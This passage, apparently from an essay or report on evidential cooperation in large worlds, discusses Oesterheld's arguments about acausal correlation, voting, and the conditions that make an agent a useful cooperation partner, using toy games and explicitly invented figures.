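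Oesterheld's first reason is that Earth has few agents compared with a multiverse, so weak correlations add up to less. His second is that people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate for causal reasons. Successful strategies in repeated games, such as tit-for-tat, tend to start by cooperating and defect only after the other side does. Sensible people can therefore get most of the benefits of cooperation without considering correlation.

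He also argues from evolution. If a planet regularly produced near-copies of its inhabitants, in proportion to their winnings in games like the donation game, agents who cooperate with their near-copies would outbreed agents who always defect. Earth is a little like this, since parents pass on genes and upbringing, and our ancestors often faced similar dilemmas. If superrationality were important here, evolution should have made it common, but most people don't seem to reason that way.

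The rarity of this reasoning doesn't show that similarity was unimportant. As Oesterheld himself says, evolution could instead have hard-wired creatures to cooperate with those who resemble them, which would give them the benefit without the reasoning. But if your relatives cooperate by instinct, your argument for cooperating is poor evidence about what they will do.

Correlation might matter more to people who are slightly kind. Suppose you value a dollar in a stranger's hands at a thousandth of a dollar in your own, and you can pay $1 to give $3 to someone whose choices are uncorrelated with yours. By itself, the gift loses you about $1. Now suppose that, if you give, you should expect 1,000 more strangers to make similar gifts to other strangers. Each of their gifts leaves people $2 better off overall, which is worth a fifth of a cent to you, so together they are worth $2. Giving is then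 worthwhile, even though you care little about the recipient and her choices are uncorrelated with yours. Kindness alone wouldn't justify the gift, and neither would correlation alone, because none of the other gifts comes to you. Voting is the easiest case for examining whether one decision could ever be evidence of 1,000 others.

### Voting

One vote has at best about a one in a million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If voting takes $10 worth of your time and you care only about yourself, it is worthwhile only if your candidate's win is worth more than $10 million to you. Yet well over a hundred million people vote. Leslie suggests that they may be moved by thoughts like "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?", and he sees their voting as the beginnings of evidential reasoning.

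Turnout by itself is weak evidence for this. Suppose a voter thinks the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. If she cares about them all equally, a one in a million chance of deciding the election is worth $30,000 to her, so she has ample causal reason to vote. Many others presumably vote from habit or because they think of themselves as voters.

EDT and CDT disagree about whether a voter ought to count correlation, and Oesterheld notes that decision theorists often mention large elections as a realistic case in which the two give different advice. There seem to be enough people on Earth for even a weak correlation to matter. Suppose your party has 50 million supporters and you expect 60% of them to vote, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. By the formula above, d is 0.0001 / 0.24, or about 0.0004. If you are a random supporter, your voting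 is evidence of about 21,000 more votes for your side.

But the other party has supporters too. If the same things affect turnout on both sides, such as the weather or a general sense of duty, your voting is also evidence of about 21,000 more votes for that party. Only the difference between the extra votes for each party matters. In the earlier model, choices depend on considerations common to everyone, considerations specific to each value system, or accidents. The common part cancels out, so the acausal case for voting depends entirely on correlation among people who want the same result.

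ECL requires correlation between people who want different things. Voting therefore isn't a small-scale example of ECL, even if Leslie is right about it, because it involves coordination among allies and no trade. If turnout depended mostly on considerations specific to each party, Leslie's argument would be stronger, and the case for ECL would be weaker if distant agents were like voters in this respect. Both arguments can succeed if the common considerations matter at least as much as the party-specific ones, because even a small party-specific effect adds up across 50 million supporters.

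You also know something about why you are voting, so you can't treat yourself as a random supporter. If you would have stayed at home without an argument about correlation, then by Oesterheld's rule about reasons, your vote is evidence only about people whom the same argument could persuade. There are probably few of them, and nothing suggests that they all support your party.

### People who accept the argument and people who don't

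Oesterheld leans towards thinking people don't have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. He infers that anyone who takes acausal considerations seriously is not strongly correlated with the average person.

The first step fits Hofstadter's experiment better than it fits the defection rates of 97%, 84% and 63%, which are consistent with a minority reasoning this way. Philosophers are also divided. Oesterheld points out that in Bourget and Chalmers's (2014) survey, decision theorists were especially likely to favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. About 30% of all respondents favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one, so two randomly chosen respondents who took a side would agree about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. However, the survey recorded opinions about a puzzle, not decisions, and some philosophers think that evidential intuitions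 are stronger in problems of cooperation.

Drescher has a different explanation for the specialists. He thinks people take acausal considerations into account implicitly, without a theory to back them up, so they can abandon them when they hear a plausible counterargument. Specialists have heard the most counterarguments. If he is right, someone who accepts superrationality is defending an intuition that ordinary cooperators share, and her choice could be evidence about theirs.

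We can test this by asking what she would do if she came to think the argument was wrong. If she would still cooperate, her choice comes from motives that many people have, not from the argument. If she would defect, her cooperating is evidence mainly about others who find the argument convincing. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared intuition determines her choice and a 50% chance that it determines an ordinary person's. If the intuition is equally likely to favour either option, and everything else that affects the two people's choices is independent, d is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

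That agrees with Oesterheld's conclusion, since 0.05 is not a strong correlation. But it isn't negligible by the standards he uses for the multiverse, where he is content with 0.01. The average person is a poor partner for ECL because she has probably never considered helping the values of distant agents, so even a strong correlation with her would do little for them. The people who matter most for ECL are those who have considered it. How closely they resemble one another is a separate question, and none of these experiments selected players for already accepting superrationality. Humans who do accept it also share a planet and often the same reading, so they have more of the common evidence that Buhler requires than two strangers in different worlds would.

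## Which correlated agents can be partners

An agent whose decisions are strongly correlated with yours can still be no use to you as a partner. She may want nothing that agents elsewhere could give her, or her choices may match yours only for reasons you can't use.

### Influence you can use

Suppose you give money to a stranger out of kindness. Many agents elsewhere are kind in much the same way, so your gift is some evidence that they are generous too. But you would have given the money anyway, and knowing about the correlation doesn't help you. Supporters of ECL therefore distinguish your total acausal influence, which includes every correlation of this sort, from your relevant influence, which is the part you can deliberately use to further your values. The argument that the relevant part is much smaller goes as follows:

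1. You can use acausal influence only by thinking about it and acting on your conclusions. Otherwise you do what you would have done anyway.
2. Once you decide in this way, your decision-making differs from that of agents who never think about acausal influence.
3. The part of your reasoning that concerns acausal influence is correlated only with the corresponding part of another agent's reasoning.
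4. So you can cooperate acausally only with agents who take acausal influence seriously.

This is close to Oesterheld's rule about reasons, and it explains how a high correlation can be worthless. An observer who sees you give might become 30 percentage points more confident that your equally kind neighbour will give too. But you already knew that you were kind, and you are deciding only whether an argument about distant agents should make you give more. Your neighbour has never heard that argument, so your d with her on this decision may be close to zero.

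The third premise seems too strong. When you reason about acausal influence, you rely on general habits, such as a willingness to act on unfamiliar arguments or a reluctance to take advantage of people. Agents who have never heard of acausal influence can have these habits too, so your decisions are probably still weakly correlated with theirs. But their actions may not help you much, because agents who have never considered distant worlds will mostly help their neighbours.

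You would not escape the argument by becoming someone who gives without calculating so that your choices match those of kind people. Your decision to change would rest on a theory about correlation, and people who are simply kind never made that decision.

Agents who ignore acausal reasoning could even count against cooperating. Treutlein extends his model by dividing agents into superrational cooperators and everyone else, and assumes the two groups act independently. He doubts this is entirely realistic, because cooperators might see their own cooperation as evidence that the others will act uncooperatively. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect.

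### Five conditions for a partner

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet, besides taking acausal influence seriously, before she can gain from ECL. An agent with nothing to gain has no reason to join.

A partner must care, at least in part, about states of the world. Someone whose only concern is that she herself never lies has nothing to gain from the cooperation of agents elsewhere, because nothing they do could make her more truthful. Oesterheld thinks few people are like this. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6% would not, although just 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 44.1% favoured theories based on duty or virtue. People who refuse to lie or kill usually also want there to be less lying and killing in general,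 and agents in other worlds can help with that.

She must also care about what happens in the distant regions where other cooperators live. This rules out egoists and altruists who care only about their own world. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and that they prefer local causes even when money would do more good abroad. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* guessed that much of the scepticism about ECL comes from people who don't care much about distant events. The reply conceded that ECL would then have less bearing on what those people should do.

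An agent can be a partner only if others can work out her values in enough detail to serve them. If a civilisation valued only one intricate sequence of sounds, which it came to revere through a historical accident, nobody elsewhere could guess the sequence. Oesterheld sketches two maps of agents' values to show how common such failures might be. On one map, values form small clusters with empty space between them, so a slightly wrong guess serves nobody. On the other, they fill a continuous region, so a slightly wrong guess serves slightly different agents from the ones intended. That would be harmless, since a cooperator doesn't need to benefit any particular species.

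Oesterheld expects values on any one planet to cluster by religion, nation and political camp. But he thinks these clusters are partly accidents of history, and that a large enough multiverse would fill many of the gaps between them. Few people on Earth combine the moral teachings of the Bible with a duty to fast during Ramadan, but on another planet the same scripture might require both. Filling the gaps would make rough guesses about other agents' values safer, but each guess might help a smaller share of agents, because they would be spread over many more value systems.

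Even if you know what an agent wants, you may be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who think about decision theory even more readily than humans do. They care only about real Namuhs, not simulated ones, and real Namuhs can't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could matter to them. He also imagines a civilisation of superb mathematicians who want only new and interesting mathematical knowledge, and who gain nothing if someone proves a result that one of them already knows. We could do mathematics for them, but they would probably find anything we could.

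Finally, both partners must be able to gain from compromise. In Oesterheld's example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples rule separate universes, and each has 100 tons of steel. They use the same decision algorithm and know it. But every ton the queen turns into staples leaves her one ton less for paperclips, and the king faces the same tradeoff, so if they trade equal amounts, neither gains anything.

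Trade can even make them worse off. In a variation of the case, each monarch becomes more efficient at making an item the more of it they make. Suppose output is the square of the steel used. If the queen puts all her steel into paperclips, she gets 10,000. If both monarchs split their steel evenly between paperclips and staples, each makes 2,500 paperclips, for a total of 5,000. The same goes for staples, so each monarch ends up with half as much of what they want.

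Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare because most resources suit some goals better than others. If the queen's steel were better for staples and the king's were better for paperclips, both would gain by working toward each other's goals. Many goals are also compatible. For example, the same citizens can be both happy and virtuous. However, agents may be best at serving their own values, which they understand better and have more practice promoting. Oesterheld expects this to matter less at present, because people with very different values often pursue the same intermediate goals, such as money and political influence.

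Some of these conditions also apply to you. ECL can guide your actions only if you can infer what some other cooperators value and help them, or if you can influence future agents who will be able to do both.

### Help from agents you cannot help

These conditions don't require the agents you help to be the ones who help you. Oesterheld illustrates this with the donation tree, in which Omega writes to a long list of people who all reason similarly. Anyone who sends C gives $2 to each of at least three people further down the list, and anyone who sends D keeps $5. The players don't know their positions. Players can't help the people who helped them, so even repeated play would give them no causal reason to cooperate.

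She can still have an acausal reason to send C. If each player who sends C helps exactly three others, then on a long list the average player has three people above her who could help her. Her sending C raises what she can expect from them by 3 × d × $2. She should therefore send C if 6d exceeds 5, that is, if d exceeds about 0.83. (This calculation is not Oesterheld's.) The threshold is high only because each C gives little in total. If each C helped thirty people, d would need to exceed only about 0.08.

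Cooperation here depends on the players not knowing their positions. If everyone knew her number, No. 1 would defect because she would see that nobody could help her. No. 2 would foresee this and defect too, and so on down the list. No. 42 would defect only because she had worked out what the 41 people above her would do. Oesterheld suggests that players in the middle of such a list may do better to skip this reasoning and assume that people with similar numbers will choose as they do. Updateless players avoid the problem.

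A similar order can arise from differences in power. In Oesterheld's case "Intergalactic relations", you lead one of many civilisations, most of which conceal themselves, so nobody knows which is the strongest. You come across a primitive civilisation that can't defend itself, and your advisers want you to destroy it and take its resources. It could never repay you for sparing it, but if you spare it, civilisations stronger than yours are more likely to spare you. Oesterheld concludes that you should reject the advice if the correlation is strong enough. He adds that preserving this ignorance might be a reason for civilisations to stay hidden. If they all displayed their power, the strongest would be in the position of No. 1.

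The same reasoning can apply between worlds that never interact. Oesterheld's character Luca cares only about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. He therefore thinks that nothing of value happens in universes that a computer could simulate. But agents in those universes may reason about decision theory and care about what happens in his universe. Luca has found ways to serve their values that require little from him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should do so, because other agents, including some he can't help, are then more likely to promote his goals.

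Ignorance can also prevent an agent from repaying you. The inhabitants of a universe with very simple physical laws might see little reason to believe in other universes and so cooperate only among themselves. Oesterheld thinks superrational agents in more complicated universes should still help them. Unlike agents who don't care about distant worlds, the inhabitants of the simple universe might value the help if they knew of it.

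### Whom you can leave out

If you leave out agents because they can't help you, this is evidence that agents you can't help will leave you out too. Oesterheld finds only one exclusion that doesn't carry this risk, which is to leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. This rule never excludes a superrational cooperator, so she loses nothing if others adopt it. The rule also fits the argument about relevant influence, since agents who never act on acausal reasoning are unlikely to respond to yours. You may have other reasons to be kind to them.

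Oesterheld considers any narrower rule risky, because even looking for a rule that favours you at other cooperators' expense is evidence that they are looking for rules that favour them. For example, most cooperators may have values that add up across worlds, and they could save themselves trouble by ignoring the few whose values require coordination, such as someone who wants a certain proof to exist exactly once. Oesterheld warns that this would make it more likely that others exclude them on different grounds.

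An example of Treutlein's shows why agents might be tempted anyway. Three players get 3 each if they serve only themselves. Players 1 and 2 can give each other a total of 5 each by working together. They can also do a lot for player 3, but she can do little for them. The outcomes are as follows:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
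| Players 1 and 2 exclude player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| Nash bargaining solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 4.78 |

Players 1 and 2 do better without player 3. But someone who thought she was equally likely to be any of the three would prefer to include everyone, because her expected payoff would be 4.78 instead of 4.33. So Oesterheld's warning applies most strongly to agents who don't know whether a rule would exclude them. Agents who know they are in a strong position need some other reason to include weak ones, such as updatelessness.

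In his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor sets a narrower limit by proposing that you cooperate mainly with the value systems you know best. Including more value systems brings in more agents who might help you, but each agent then has to divide their attention among more values. It takes much longer to work out how best to help three hundred value systems than three. Gloor concludes that the gains come from finding shared priorities and using each agent's strengths, and that the number of participants adds little.

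This limit seems safer than excluding weak agents, because studying unfamiliar values takes effort for everyone. But it favors agents whose values are widely known. Simple value systems such as utilitarianism are probably familiar in many worlds, while local and complicated ones may be familiar in very few. An agent with obscure values would lose most of the help she could otherwise receive under Gloor's rule, and might well reject it. If you accept the rule because you expect your own values to be widely known, you make the same mistake as Gloor's Straightforwardist.

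### Clusters by strength of correlation

Oesterheld also asks to what extent superrational agents would form clusters, with each agent mainly helping those with whom it is most strongly correlated. In simple arrangements, a stronger correlation can make helping worthwhile even when the benefit is smaller. He doesn't know whether this still holds in more complicated arrangements, where the agents you help may not be the ones who help you.

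A simple case suggests that it can, and that clusters could form. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally large groups, with a d of 0.5 between members of the same group and 0.05 between members of different groups. Each agent must help either one member of her own group or one member of the other. The threshold is again the ratio of the two correlations, so helping a member of the other group is better only if the help is worth more than ten times as much to its recipient as help within a group.

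The effect of clustering on ECL would depend on what the members of each group have in common. If they share a decision theory but have many different values, they can still trade, and clustering only limits how far the trade extends. Oesterheld mentions that two AI systems explicitly built on the same decision theory might be more strongly correlated than two humans. But he thinks the question matters most if correlation is especially strong among agents with the same values. Helping your own group would then just mean promoting your own values, which would leave little or no trade.

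### An invented count of partners

The following example uses invented figures to show how these requirements combine. It starts with a trillion agents who are correlated with you to some degree, and each share applies to the agents who met all the earlier requirements.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on acausal reasoning | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Cares about states of the world | 80% | 800 million |
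| Cares about distant regions | 25% | 200 million |
| Has values that others can infer | 50% | 100 million |
| Wants something that others have the power to provide | 50% | 50 million |
| Can gain from a compromise | 40% | 20 million |

Changing just two of these shares has a very large effect on the result:

| Share who act on acausal reasoning | 90% care about distant regions | 25% care | 1% care |
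|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7.2 billion | 2 billion | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72 million | 20 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 72,000 | 20,000 | 800 |

The largest figure is nine million times the smallest, and nobody has evidence that would rule out either. There is some evidence about humans for the first three requirements. Experiments and surveys give a rough idea of how open people are to acausal reasoning, and the survey of philosophers suggests that most people care about states of the world. Charitable giving suggests that concern fades with distance, but it doesn't show what share of people care about other universes. There are only arguments like Oesterheld's about the last three requirements, and there are no data on any of the six for agents other than humans.

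The shares also depend on one another. Agents who care only about their own surroundings have little reason to think about cooperating with distant worlds, so most agents who act on such reasoning probably care about what happens there. Multiplying shares taken from the whole population would therefore remove many of the same agents twice.

The two shares in the second table affect your decision in different ways. If acausal reasoning is equally rare among agents who share your values and agents who don't, making it rarer doesn't change the ratio between the two groups. With very many agents, its rarity therefore makes almost no difference to whether you should cooperate. It would matter if, for example, you thought agents with your values were more likely than others to be cooperators.

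Agents who share your values care about distant regions if you do, so this requirement removes only agents with other values. If the share of agents with other values who care about distant regions falls from 25% to 1%, you have one twenty-fifth as many partners but the same number of like-minded agents, and the benefit needed to justify cooperating becomes 25 times as large.
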